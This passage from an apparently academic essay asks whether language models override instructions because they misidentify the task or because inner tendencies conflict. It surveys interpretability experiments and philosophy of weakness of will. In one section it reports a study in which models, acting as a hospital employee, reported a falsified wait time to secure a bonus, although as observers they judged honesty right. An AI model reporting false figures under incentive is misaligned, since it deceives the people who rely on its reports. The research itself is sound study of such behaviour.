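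Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, looked for two rules at once in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompts demonstrated a hidden arithmetic operation, such as addition, but one demonstration followed a different operation. That example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across this task and one with invented words, and it still reduced accuracy alongside seven correct examples. When it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer usually followed the corrupted operation, 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B.

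Probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers. Jiao and colleagues also used the logit lens, the layer-by-layer conversion into word probabilities that Rana used, and found almost no confidence in either operation until the late layers. By the end, the correct operation had a probability of about 0.39 and the corrupted one 0.22, compared with 0.53 and zero when all the demonstrations were correct.

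This is weak evidence for the conflict account, though it looks like the pattern that account predicts. The prompt contained several examples of the correct operation, so a probe could detect that operation even if the model had merely stored what the examples show. Also, neither operation was a familiar answer. Both rules came from the prompt, as competing evidence that a Bayesian would also have to weigh.

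A result from robotics instead points toward misidentification. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In 45 runs, an altered instruction made the robot carry out a task from its training instead of the requested one. The researchers compared the model's internal state with the states that ten training instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match came from the instruction for the task the robot carried out. Comparing the wording of the instructions alone identified that task in only 22 runs. So the state represented the wrong task, as the misidentification account predicts. But all ten candidates were training tasks, so the comparison could not show whether the model also represented the requested one.

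The main confound is that a probe can read information that the model does not use. Suppose an activation is $h=h_0+s\,d$, where $s$ is 1 if the prompt contains the instruction and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is some direction. A probe that measures the activation along $d$ recovers $s$ perfectly. If the later layers read the activation only through a matrix $W$ for which $Wd=0$, then

$$Wh=Wh_0+s\,Wd=Wh_0,$$

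and the instruction has no effect on the output through this activation. The inert task representations that Li and colleagues found are a milder case of the same thing.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) measures how closely readability and behaviour are related in robot models. Training on instruction-following raised the average score of a probe for the instructed object from 0.51 to 0.66, and the robot's success rate from 7 to 45 per cent. After the analysis controlled for which model was acting, robots still tended to succeed more often on instructions with higher probe scores, but this link was not statistically significant with only 15 scenes.

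A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. According to *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens can't read the task from them. The researcher may also have probed the wrong token, since Li and colleagues found that function vectors, like task vectors, work mainly when taken from the colon just before the answer. And *Patches of Nonlinearity* points out that a model that can't do a task may never form a representation of the instruction, which is a reason to test only tasks the model has been shown to perform.

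### Transplanting a task vector

A researcher can also change the model's internal state instead of reading it. They can extract a vector for the instructed task from prompts that the model answers correctly, add it to a run that would otherwise end in an override, and check whether the model gives the instructed answer.

Both accounts predict that transplanting an instruction vector can work. In the earlier numerical example, the log odds for the instructed task were $-0.29$. If the vector adds 1, they become 0.71 and the probability of the instructed answer rises from 0.43 to 0.67. On the misidentification account, the vector has corrected the model's estimate of its task, while on the conflict account, the model already had the right task and the vector strengthened it. A larger push can help without adding new information, as when Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. A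 failed transplant is also weak evidence for either account, because Davidson and colleagues' vectors also worked poorly on prompts with shuffled demonstrations, where the text gave the model misleading evidence.

Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, came close to rescuing an override this way. They asked models that accept images to estimate the age of the person in a photograph. When the models recognised a celebrity, they tended to recall the person's current age instead of judging the face. Gemma 3, for instance, put Will Smith at 50 in a photograph taken when he was 32. The researchers describe this as the model forming a different task vector when it recognises someone. They averaged the activations for recognised and unrecognised people, and shifted each new vector $t$ by three times the difference:

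$$t'=t+3\,(t_{\text{unrecognised}}-t_{\text{recognised}}).$$

Across five models and two sets of photographs, the average error fell by 10.8 per cent. The largest fall was 25 per cent, for Gemma 3 on photographs of non-celebrities. The error rose slightly in two of the ten combinations of model and photograph set.

Imgrund and colleagues give a misidentification account, in which the models recall the person's age instead of judging it from the face. But the two averages came from photographs of people the models recognised and people they did not, so the difference between the averages may represent recognition itself. If so, the shift weakened the memory that supplied the rival answer, which would also help if the conflict account is right.

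A transplant can also replace the model's computation instead of correcting it. Chen and colleagues took robots that were successfully carrying out a task and, at every step, overwrote the internal state with one from a different task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 controls. But the robot never completed the other task, and it stopped completing the original one, which it completed in all 200 control runs. The injected state included an outdated image of another scene, so the robot no longer had a current view of its own.

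*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) traces such a replacement in more detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain attention heads normally attend to "Mary" and copy the name. After the researchers injected a state containing a different name, the heads still attended to "Mary" but wrote the injected name. A random injection of the same size made them write neither name. A transplanted vector may therefore produce the instructed answer by overwhelming the existing state, so an experiment needs random vectors of equal length as a control.

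Researchers would learn more by reversing the transplant, that is, by inserting the state from an override into a neutral prompt with a different input. If the model then performs the familiar task, that task was active in the override. To test whether the instructed task was also active, they could subtract the familiar task's vector from the state before inserting it. What remains should make the model perform the instructed task if the conflict account is right, and do nothing useful if the misidentification account is right. The subtraction could fail if the two vectors overlap, so researchers would first have to check that it works on a state built by adding the two vectors.

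### Removing the push towards the familiar answer

Researchers could switch off the components that promote the familiar answer while leaving the model's representation of the task intact. On the conflict account, the model has registered the instructed task but the familiar answer overrides it late in the computation, so the model should now give the instructed answer. The misidentification account predicts that the familiar answer will become less likely but the instructed one will not replace it, because no component was promoting it.

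An early experiment with this logic showed models losing a correct answer in their later layers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models demonstrations from 14 classification tasks. In the misleading prompts, every label was consistently wrong, as in the flipped-label tests. The researchers used the logit lens to read the model's provisional answer after each layer, then scored it against the true labels. Accuracy was similar with correct and misleading demonstrations up to a "critical layer", after which it fell on the misleading prompts.

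They then switched off everything after a chosen layer, only the attention heads, or only the feed-forward parts. These are the average accuracies on the misleading prompts.

| Model | Full model (%) | Without late layers (%) | Without late attention heads (%) | Without late feed-forward parts (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
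| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads account for nearly the whole effect. Five of them attended to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class as the new one. Removing these five closed 38.9 per cent of the gap between correct and misleading prompts on average, while removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose the five heads using a toy task with vegetables, sports and animals, so the same heads contribute to the gap across quite different tasks. In GPT-NeoX, however, switching off the late layers made almost no difference.

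The roles here are the reverse of those in an override, because GPT-J loses the familiar label and its late heads promote the one demonstrated in the prompt. The intermediate answer may also reflect staged inference, in which the model starts from its prior and takes in the evidence from the demonstrations later. Halawi and colleagues' own explanation is that the model encodes whether a demonstration is correct only after the critical layer.

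Under staged inference, if a model starts from the prior during an override, the familiar answer should lead in the middle layers and the instructed answer should gain on it later, as the model takes the instruction into account. If the instructed answer instead led in the middle layers and then lost to the familiar one, that would be much better evidence for conflict than anything in the flipped-label experiments. The logit lens suits this test better than a probe because, as Halawi and colleagues argue, an answer readable with the lens already lies in a direction that the model uses to produce its output.

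Jiao and colleagues also switched off two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to one demonstration, and their output changes sharply when that demonstration is corrupted. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, support the correct rule less once a corrupted example appears. Switching off vulnerability heads gave a relative improvement of up to 11.1 per cent (in Llama-3.2-3B), and switching off susceptible heads gave up to 10.3 per cent (in Qwen3-0.6B). No combination improved Qwen3-4B by more than 2 per cent. Switching off random heads made all four models worse.

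Ten of the 20 most susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B were the same for arithmetic and for invented words, so this model seems to have some general mechanism for choosing a rule in its late layers. But most of the damage remained after the researchers switched off either group of heads. Early heads mattered about as much as late ones, which suggests that part of the error occurred before the rules competed for the output.

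The main confound in all these experiments is that removing components disturbs the model in other ways. Setting a head's output to zero can give later layers activations they never normally receive, so Halawi and colleagues suggest substituting the head's average output. They also report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the demonstrations were correct, so a gain on misleading prompts need not come from removing a competing process. A researcher studying overrides would therefore have to apply the same removal to prompts where the model follows the instruction. The researcher would also need to track the instructed answer's logit, because Wang found when patching redefined words that weakening the familiar answer doesn't help if the instructed answer's logit falls further.

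### One variable for which source to follow

A model that has to choose between two sources of answers might represent the choice as a single number. Minder, Du and colleagues looked for such a number in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). Each of their prompts contains a false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, and a question about the same fact. An instruction tells the model either to rely only on this context or to ignore it. The two versions of the prompt are otherwise identical, and the model scores a point only if it answers "London" when told to rely on the context and "Paris" when told to ignore it.

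The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and then searched for a direction $u$ in the residual stream, of length 1, that encodes which source to use. They trained the direction on pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, by swapping the component along $u$ between the two prompts and rewarding a swapped answer. To set the choice by hand, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and replaced the residual stream $h$ after layer 16 with

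$$\tilde h=(I-uu^{\top})h+c\,u.$$

The first term removes $h$'s component along $u$, and the second adds a chosen amount back. The model should use the context when $c=6$ and rely on its own knowledge when $c=-6$.

This got both answers right for 83 per cent of pairs, compared with 95 per cent when the model could read the instruction. In the version without the extra fine-tuning, the same direction worked for 73 per cent of pairs, far more than written instructions did. It failed completely in the pretrained model without examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

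A single switch does not by itself favour either account. When there are only two candidate tasks, the posterior is one number, so a model that infers its task needs only one variable to store the result. A model that arbitrates between two tendencies could also store the outcome in one variable. The switch does count against a contest between two finished answers in the last layers. Changing the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the choice, but "London" did not become probable until after layer 24. The model apparently selects which source to use before it retrieves the answer, as the misidentification account requires.

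Across different versions of Llama, performance on the task had a correlation of 0.908 with how far apart the two instructions pushed the model along $u$. The poorer versions failed to set their position along $u$ properly, which hints that their failures were more like misidentifying the task than like identifying it and then resolving a conflict wrongly. But the correlation compares versions of a model, and a researcher would need the same measurement on individual prompts, comparing overrides with successes. Minder and colleagues also leave open whether this direction affects instruction-following in general.

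If the misidentified-task account is right, the switch stores an inference about which source the user means, so evidence about that should move it. If the inner-conflict account is right, the switch stores the outcome of a contest between answers, so anything that strengthens one of them should move it. An experiment could separate the two by mentioning Paris in an unrelated sentence earlier in the prompt, which makes the word easier to produce but gives almost no evidence about which source to use. Using more famous facts would not separate them, because a passage that contradicts a famous fact is also more likely to contain a mistake.

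With more than two tasks, more than one number is needed. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes hidden states in which a set of weights, one for each task, determines the output. The researchers replaced these weights with random ones and compared the output with the mixture of predictions that the new weights implied. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.11 to 0.03 in one experiment and from 0.23 to 0.06 in another. Steering failed when the researchers assigned the weights to the wrong tasks. These weights act like the weights in a Bayesian average over tasks. To test whether they equal the posterior, a researcher would have to change the evidence in the prompt and measure how the weights respond.

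### Informing and urging

The remaining experiment needs no access to the model's activations. It compares two additions to a prompt that fails. One tells the model which task the user means, for example by saying that someone deliberately edited a well-known puzzle. The other repeats the instruction more forcefully. If the model has misidentified the task, the clarification should help more than the repetition. If it has identified the task but a habit is stronger than the instruction, the clarification should be redundant and the repetition should help, if anything does.

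Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, measured the effect of urging a model to follow a constraint. The system message, in which a developer sets rules for the model, contained one constraint, such as answering in English, and the user's message contained an incompatible one, such as answering in French. The researchers then added "You must always follow this constraint." to the system message, which is the one the model should follow.

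| Model | Complexity of the instructions | Compliance without the added sentence (%) | Compliance with it (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Simple | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rich | 7.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Simple | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rich | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Simple | 4.9 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Rich | 4.3 | 25.3 |

Urging had little effect on the smaller models. It helped the largest model noticeably more, but that model still disobeyed most of the time. Changing activations worked far better, raising compliance on the same prompts to between 70 and 92 per cent. The researchers amplified the stored information from the system's constraint and damped the information from the user's in the attention heads where the user's constraint contributed more to the output. The model had evidently encoded the system's constraint well enough to follow it, but this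 does not prove conflict, because damping the user's message also removes evidence for the rival task.

Informing models has had mixed results. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling models that system messages outrank user messages hardly helped. Jang and colleagues got modest gains from hinting that a problem contained no typos, whereas Camassa and Shiller helped Gemma-3 12B a great deal by warning it that they had scripted the earlier replies. In the experiment on photographs, Imgrund and colleagues tried several prompts that told the models to disregard who the person was or to concentrate on appearance, and none changed the predictions. Those prompts both restated the task and urged the model to do it. These experiments used different models and prompts, and none compared informing with urging on the same failures.

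Zeng and colleagues also tested cues about whose constraint matters more. They put both constraints in the user's message and, for instance, attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. The models followed the constraint from the more authoritative source 31 to 61 per cent of the time. These rates are much higher than those for system messages, but they don't show that the cue worked, because a model that ignored it might follow either constraint about half the time.

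Even a direct comparison would face the difficulty that emphasis is evidence. Someone who writes "permanently infertile, and I mean permanently" has shown that the adjective is not a slip. In the Bayesian sum, an emphatic sentence $E$ adds

$$\log\frac{p(E\mid A)}{p(E\mid B)},$$

where $A$ is the instructed task and $B$ the familiar one. This is positive whenever people emphasise instructions that they really mean. So if urging helps, a defender of the misidentification account can say that it informed the model.

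Experimenters can remove the information by telling the model that a program adds the same emphatic sentence to every prompt. Then $p(E\mid A)=p(E\mid B)$ and the term is zero. A model that weighs evidence well should ignore the sentence, but the sentence could still strengthen a tendency to obey. The informing sentence should say that someone changed the puzzle without saying what the change was, because repeating the altered condition would also give the command a second time. The two additions should be equally long.

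### One design for a single set of overrides

The text version of the Stroop task would suit a combined experiment. Its two tasks, naming the colour on the label and reading the colour word, are simple enough to give clean task vectors. The answers are single words, and smaller models make many errors.

1. The researchers write 1,000 items and keep those on which the model names the label correctly when the word is neutral ("table"), reads the colour word when there is no instruction, and still reads it when the instruction asks for the label. These are the overrides. Items on which the model obeys serve as the comparison.
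2. They divide the overrides in half, use one half to choose layers and attention heads, and report results only for the other.
3. At the last token before the answer, they copy the state into a new item with different colours and no instruction. They repeat this after subtracting the vector for reading the word. The new colours matter because a state that merely contained the original answer would reproduce that answer.
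4. In the original run, they replace the late heads that most favour the word with those heads' average outputs.
5. They find the direction that separates the two tasks on neutral items, and record where each override falls along it. They then measure how far an informative sentence moves it, compared with an irrelevant earlier mention of the colour word.
6. They add an informative sentence, an emphatic one, or an emphatic one that the prompt describes as automatic.

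Transplanting the vector for naming the label into cases where the model overrides the instruction is only a check on the method. If this doesn't restore the right answer, the researchers have chosen the wrong layer or the wrong vector.

| Measurement on the overrides | Misidentification predicts | Conflict predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Task performed in the new item | Reading the word | Reading the word, or a mixture |
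| The same after subtraction | Neither task | Naming the label |
| Answer without the late heads | Still not the label's colour | The label's colour |
| Position along the task direction | Where it is when the model reads words | In between, or where it is when the model names labels |
| What moves that position | The informative sentence | The irrelevant mention of the colour word |
| Most helpful addition to the prompt | The informative sentence | Either emphatic sentence |

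Of the tests in the table, subtraction and the removal of late heads bear most directly on whether the instructed task was present and active. They should count for more than the prompts, because a model may fail to use what it is told. The researchers should also classify each override separately. If half came from misidentification and half from conflict, the averages would weakly resemble what each account predicts.

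Some results would count against both accounts. Suppose that the state from an override makes the model name the label in the new item, even without any subtraction, and that this state sits at the same position along the task direction as the states from successes. Suppose also that removing the late heads leaves the model with no clear answer instead of the label's colour, and that none of the added sentences helps. The model would have identified the right task, and there would be no sign that a competing process was suppressing a correct answer. The most likely explanation would be that it took the colour from the wrong place in the prompt. Researchers could check this by swapping the positions of the word and the label and changing nothing else. If the model then gave the label's colour, it would have been choosing its answer by position in the text.

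## Whether a misidentified task rules out a suppressed desire

Suppose such experiments showed that, in some override, the model had settled on the wrong task before it answered. It would be tempting to conclude that the model made a plain mistake and that no desire was involved. The argument would run as follows:

1. A weak-willed agent judges one act to be better and does another.
2. A model that has misidentified its task has not judged the instructed act to be better.
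3. So its override is an error, not weakness of will.
4. An override that is not weakness of will involves no suppressed desire.

The suppressed desire could be a desire to comply, which a habit overrides, or a desire to give the familiar answer, which instructions normally suppress. The third step is right about many overrides, but the fourth does not follow from it.

### Socrates and Davidson on weakness of will

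In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that weakness of will exists. He argues that nobody who knows or believes a better course is available will continue with a worse one. People who seem to give in to pleasure are, he says, ignorant of its true size, because a nearby pleasure, like a nearby object, looks larger than a distant one. On the misidentification account, a model that seems unable to obey an instruction has similarly made a wrong estimate of which task the text calls for.

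The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out R. M. Hare's modern version of this view. Hare held that anyone who sincerely accepts that they ought to do something does it if they can. In his account, the apparent exceptions are people who cannot help themselves or who say "I ought to" and mean only that most others would say they ought to. One objection is that many ordinary lapses fit neither description. J. L. Austin gives the example of a diner who takes two portions of a dessert with one portion per guest. The diner may be going against his principles, but he does it calmly and without losing control of himself.

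In 1970, Donald Davidson tried to explain how such cases are possible. By his definition, an agent who does $b$ is weak-willed if they do it intentionally, believe they could do $a$ instead, and judge that $a$ would be better, all things considered. Davidson also accepted two principles that seem to rule out weakness of will. The first is that an agent who judges $a$ better than $b$ wants to do $a$ more. The second is that an agent who wants to do $a$ more, and believes they could do either, will do $a$ if they do either intentionally.

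Davidson's solution depends on the words "all things considered", which mark a conditional judgment that $a$ is better relative to all the reasons the agent has considered. The two principles concern the unconditional judgment that $a$ is simply better. Davidson equates this judgment with an intention, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The diner can judge that one portion is better, all things considered, yet base his unconditional judgment on the taste alone. According to *Davidson on Actions*, a thesis on this theory, a strong desire causes that unconditional judgment without being a sufficient reason for it.

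Davidson's theory gives a reason to doubt the second premise. In one of Camassa and Shiller's transcripts, the model reasoned that its response should be "USA" and then answered "EU". Suppose its written conclusion counts as the conditional judgment, and the task state that forms just before the answer counts as the unconditional one. Then the model judged correctly in light of the whole prompt but still settled on the wrong task at the last step, which is how Davidson describes weakness of will. So a misidentified task rules out weakness of will only if the model never reached the right verdict earlier.

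This depends on a disputed part of the theory. Tenenbaum notes that many philosophers reject Davidson's claim that the weak-willed agent accepts an unconditional judgment in favour of the worse act, and some think people can act against their unconditional judgments too. On their view, the transcript might show only that the model changed its mind. A diner who resolves to take one portion but forgets before the dish arrives isn't weak-willed.

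The case of the infertile rabbits is easier to classify. The model compared the two readings, dismissed the literal one as trivial, and solved the puzzle it thought was intended. It did what it had judged better, so the second premise holds and the model did not show weakness of will.

Whether the model made an error depends on the function of its task state. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that on a common view an internal state can misrepresent something only if its function is to track that thing, and that a model's training can supply this function. Pretraining selects for states that predict how a text continues. A text that nearly matches a famous puzzle usually is that puzzle, so a pretrained model that infers the original may be doing what its training selected for. Post-training on instructions gives a reason to say that the state should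 track what the user asked. The same inference could therefore be an error in an assistant but not in the pretrained model it was trained from.

### Why an error does not exclude a desire

A cook who picks up salt instead of sugar by mistake still wants a sweet cake. People have desires in situations other than weakness of will. By Davidson's own principle, anyone who judges one act better than another also wants to do it more, so desires accompany both successful actions and honest mistakes. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that a model that solves the wrong puzzle wants to solve that puzzle.

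A desire can also cause the mistake. Someone who hopes for good news may misread a letter of rejection. If post-training had given a model something like a desire to produce full, impressive solutions, it might take a trivial puzzle for a hard one because the hard one gives it more to do. The misidentification account would then be correct about the immediate cause but leave out the desire behind it. Still, an override alone is poor evidence of a desire, because a mistaken inference can produce the same output.

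### Which way a prior fits

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, so if the two differ, the belief should change. If the world doesn't match a desire, the agent has some reason to change the world. Elizabeth Anscombe's example is a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has bought the wrong thing, but if the detective writes "butter", the detective has to correct his notes.

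During pretraining, a model's prior over tasks is like the detective's notes, because the text already exists and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's predictions don't match it. When the model generates text, the prior is more like the shopping list, because the system draws each token from the model's distribution and so makes the text fit the predictions.

A model's prior does not become a desire just because the model produces text from its own predictions. A weather simulator also produces storms from its own forecast, without wanting rain. A better test is how the model responds when the text departs from its prediction. After scripted replies in French, many models continued in French, as one would expect if they had revised their estimate of the task. A model that wanted to write Russian would have tried to return the conversation to Russian.

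Some philosophers who work on predictive processing doubt that beliefs and desires differ so deeply. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors, either by revising the prediction, as in perception, or by acting to make the input match. Raising an arm means strongly predicting that the arm is up and keeping that prediction, despite contrary sensory input, until the muscles make it true. A desire is then a prior strong enough to withstand contrary evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point to a related framework, active inference, in which an agent acts to stay close to a probability distribution that represents its desired behaviour.

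One objection to this view is that people want things they don't expect, such as recovery from a grave illness, and expect things they don't want. A defender can separate the priors that forecast events from those that guide action, but this only renames the distinction between belief and desire. Another objection is that an agent that only avoided surprise would be content in a dark, silent room. The usual reply is that people also have strong priors about being fed and having company, but those priors seem to be desires. A third objection is that someone who keeps expecting to be well against all the evidence is irrational, while someone who keeps wanting to be well is not.

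If the view is correct, a language model's strongest priors might count as desires in a thin sense. But saying that the model wants to give the Fibonacci numbers would then mean little more than that it assigns them a high probability, even against contrary evidence. It would not support the other claims people usually have in mind when they speak of a suppressed desire.

### Reward that works like evidence

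Biases from post-training look like better candidates for desires, since developers train models to score highly on a measure of what people like. Korbak and colleagues show, however, that a common form of this training can be described entirely as inference. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ the model in training and $r(x)$ the reward for an output $x$, the training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0).$$

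The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original distribution, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the best possible model would produce only the single output with the highest reward. With it, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in the place of the evidence.

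To take invented numbers, suppose that the original model answers a question with bullet points 30 per cent of the time and with plain paragraphs 70 per cent of the time. Bullet points earn a reward of 1, paragraphs earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The bulleted answer is multiplied by $e^{2}\approx7.39$, so its new probability is

$$\frac{0.30\times7.39}{0.30\times7.39+0.70}\approx0.76.$$

A Bayesian who began at 0.30 and then received evidence 7.39 times more likely if the text called for bullet points than if it did not would also end at 0.76. The reward counts for more when the penalty is smaller, so the probability would be 0.54 with $\beta=1$ and 0.96 with $\beta=0.25$.

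Reward can contribute to an override in the same way. In the earlier example, prior odds of 20 to 1 contributed $-3.00$ to the log odds of the instructed task, and the instruction contributed 2.71. All of the $-3.00$ could come from how often the familiar text occurs, or $-1.00$ could come from its frequency and $-2.00$ from reward. The total is $-0.29$ in both cases, so the model overrides the instruction equally often. Nobody could tell from the formula or these outputs whether the bias is more like a belief or a desire.

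The origin of the bias doesn't settle whether it is a belief or a desire either. In their derivation, Korbak and colleagues use the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward in place of evidence. The result looks like a desire because this assumption stipulates what counts as good output rather than recording an observation of the world. But what human raters prefer is also a fact, and a model might store the result of its training as a belief about how assistants write.

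Real training may not reach this optimum. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and that their theory doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. Developers may also stop training early instead of relying on an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that the formal result holds in that case, and treats results about the limit of training as only suggestive of what happens in practice. If training stops short of the optimum, the resulting bias may match neither the reward nor any sensible posterior.

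### Whether the bias yields to evidence

One could instead ask how the bias changes when the model gets good evidence about the task, as in the comparison of informing with urging. Such evidence should correct a misjudgment, but a model that prefers the familiar answer could be certain which task it was instructed to do and still not do it.

The difficulty is that a stubborn prior and a standing preference can behave alike. Suppose the prior odds are a million to one for the familiar task, and the prompt contains evidence of 1,000 to 1 for the instructed one. The log odds are

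$$-13.82+6.91=-6.91,$$

so the instructed answer has a probability of about 0.001. Another model might consider the tasks equally likely beforehand but have a preference that adds 13.82 to the familiar answer's logit. It would give the same answers on this prompt. It would do so however much evidence the prompt contained, because in both models the bias adds the same constant. In extreme cases a prior cannot yield at all. Korbak and colleagues describe a dialogue system that must never curse, whose ideal distribution gives every text with a curse a probability of zero. No evidence in a prompt could raise that, although the distribution contains nothing but probabilities.

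Desires respond to evidence too. The diner may lose interest in the dessert when he learns that it contains coffee. The test therefore has to measure something other than how often the answer changes. Researchers could measure the model's estimate of the task separately from its answer, perhaps along a direction like the one Minder and colleagues found. The estimate should stay wrong if the cause is a strong prior, but be right if a preference affects only the choice of answer. Researchers could also change the consequences of each answer while keeping the user's request the same. This should affect the answers of a model that desires some outcome, but not those of a model that only misjudges the task.

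### Acting against a stated judgment

The experiment closest to a test for weakness of will compares what a model calls right with what it does. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, had Claude and GPT models write scenarios in which breaking a norm brings some advantage, and tested other models on them. In one, Dana works in a hospital office, and the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital receives a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for Dana's job. The options are to report 38, to report 29, or to ask for an extension. One prompt asks the model, as an observer, which option is right, and another has it choose as Dana. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged the honest report to be right, but as Dana it reported 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

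Each scenario also had a version without the incentive. These are the average probabilities, over 136 scenarios, that the model gave to the norm-breaking option.

| | Acting | Judging | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With the incentive | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without the incentive | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Most of the difference appears even when the model has nothing to gain. The incentive adds 0.054 to it before rounding, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.021 to 0.086. Uncertain judgments don't seem to explain this increase. Rewording the question changed the model's stated judgment in 30 per cent of scenarios, but the incentive added more, 0.079, in the scenarios where all four wordings gave the same judgment.

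Two features of the design inflated the raw difference. First, the model reasoned before it judged, but when it acted it had to answer immediately with a single letter. When it gave only a letter for both judging and acting, the difference fell to 0.084 with the incentive and 0.055 without it. Second, Reblitz-Richardson chose the 136 scenarios partly because the model tended to break the norm in them. Over a wider set of 586 scenarios, the incentive added only 0.018.

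On the wider set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed an effect of 0.028, while Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B (answering without reasoning) showed no detectable effect. All five models moved strongly toward the violation when an operator ordered it, so the test could have detected a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained weights, so the difference between them must come from post-training.

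These results could mean that judging and acting are different tasks. When the model is asked which option is right, its task is to give an ethical verdict. When the prompt begins "You are Dana", its task may be to show what a frightened employee would do, and real employees sometimes report false figures that an observer would condemn. The model would then be right about both tasks without contradicting itself. Reblitz-Richardson favours a related explanation, in which the incentive gives the actor a goal that the observer doesn't have. Asking the model to predict what Dana will do could help to test the first explanation. If its prediction matched its choices as Dana, it would probably be playing a character rather than acting against its own judgment.

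The conflict account would treat the two prompts as one task, in which the model knows the right option but the incentive tempts it to choose otherwise. One result supports this account. Models were less likely to choose the violating option when they reasoned about the stakes before acting than when they restated the situation in an answer of the same maximum length. The probability fell by 0.35 in Llama-3.1 and 0.08 in OLMo-3. But reasoning about the stakes also makes the prompt look more like an ethics exercise, and in OLMo-3, a sentence that only named the norm had about a third of the effect. Reasoning also reduced violations by about the same proportion when there was no incentive, which suggests that it wasn't specifically overcoming a temptation, though the data don't rule out a modest effect of that kind.

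Hare pointed out that people sometimes say "I ought to" and mean only that others would say so. In 264 further scenarios where following a written approval rule harmed an absent third party, reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule and away from protecting that person. It moved Llama-3.1 towards contacting whoever had to approve the exception, which kept to the rule but didn't prevent the harm. The model's apparent better judgment may likewise be closer to a report of the stated rule and, if so, a model that breaks the rule isn't acting against its own judgment.

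Another problem is that the prompts were separate, so no single run both judged that 38 was right and entered 29. A weak-willed person, by contrast, holds the judgment while acting against it. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) discusses agents that keep a belief while judging it unjustified, and asks whether such conflicting states belong to one agent. In the paper's main example, an agent correctly finds a security flaw and keeps that conclusion even though its self-assessment, based on a mistaken warning, is that the reasoning was faulty. Agolli argues that this can be a sign of competence, because the process that keeps conclusions may use information unavailable to the self-assessment. So even a real conflict between a model's actions and its self-reports need not involve a desire or a fault of will.

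### What each account would need to show

A desire belongs in the misidentification account only if it explains either the mistake or what the model does after making it. Researchers could test whether a desire explains the mistake by giving a model equally familiar puzzles, varying how useful the wrong reading would be for a goal the model seems to have, and checking whether it misreads more often when the wrong reading is useful. If familiarity alone predicts the misreadings, there is no reason to add a desire to the explanation.

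The conflict account also has to show more than a conflict, because two tendencies can conflict without either being a desire. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model can have a general mechanism for judging whether a syllogism is valid, which its knowledge of the world overrides when the conclusion is false. Here a rule conflicts with something like a belief. Similarly, the attention heads that copy repeated text raise a word's logit without representing any outcome that the model could want.

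Millière and Buckner also describe Patrick Butlin's standard for desire. Under this standard, an agent selects actions for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have learned a coherent set of them. Millière and Buckner conclude that most agents built on language models fall short because designers specify the goals. Post-training might eventually produce a model that meets the standard, but highly rewarding one kind of answer is not enough. Researchers still dispute whether language models have beliefs, partly because the models' answers vary so much with the wording of the prompt. The same instability would count against stable desires.

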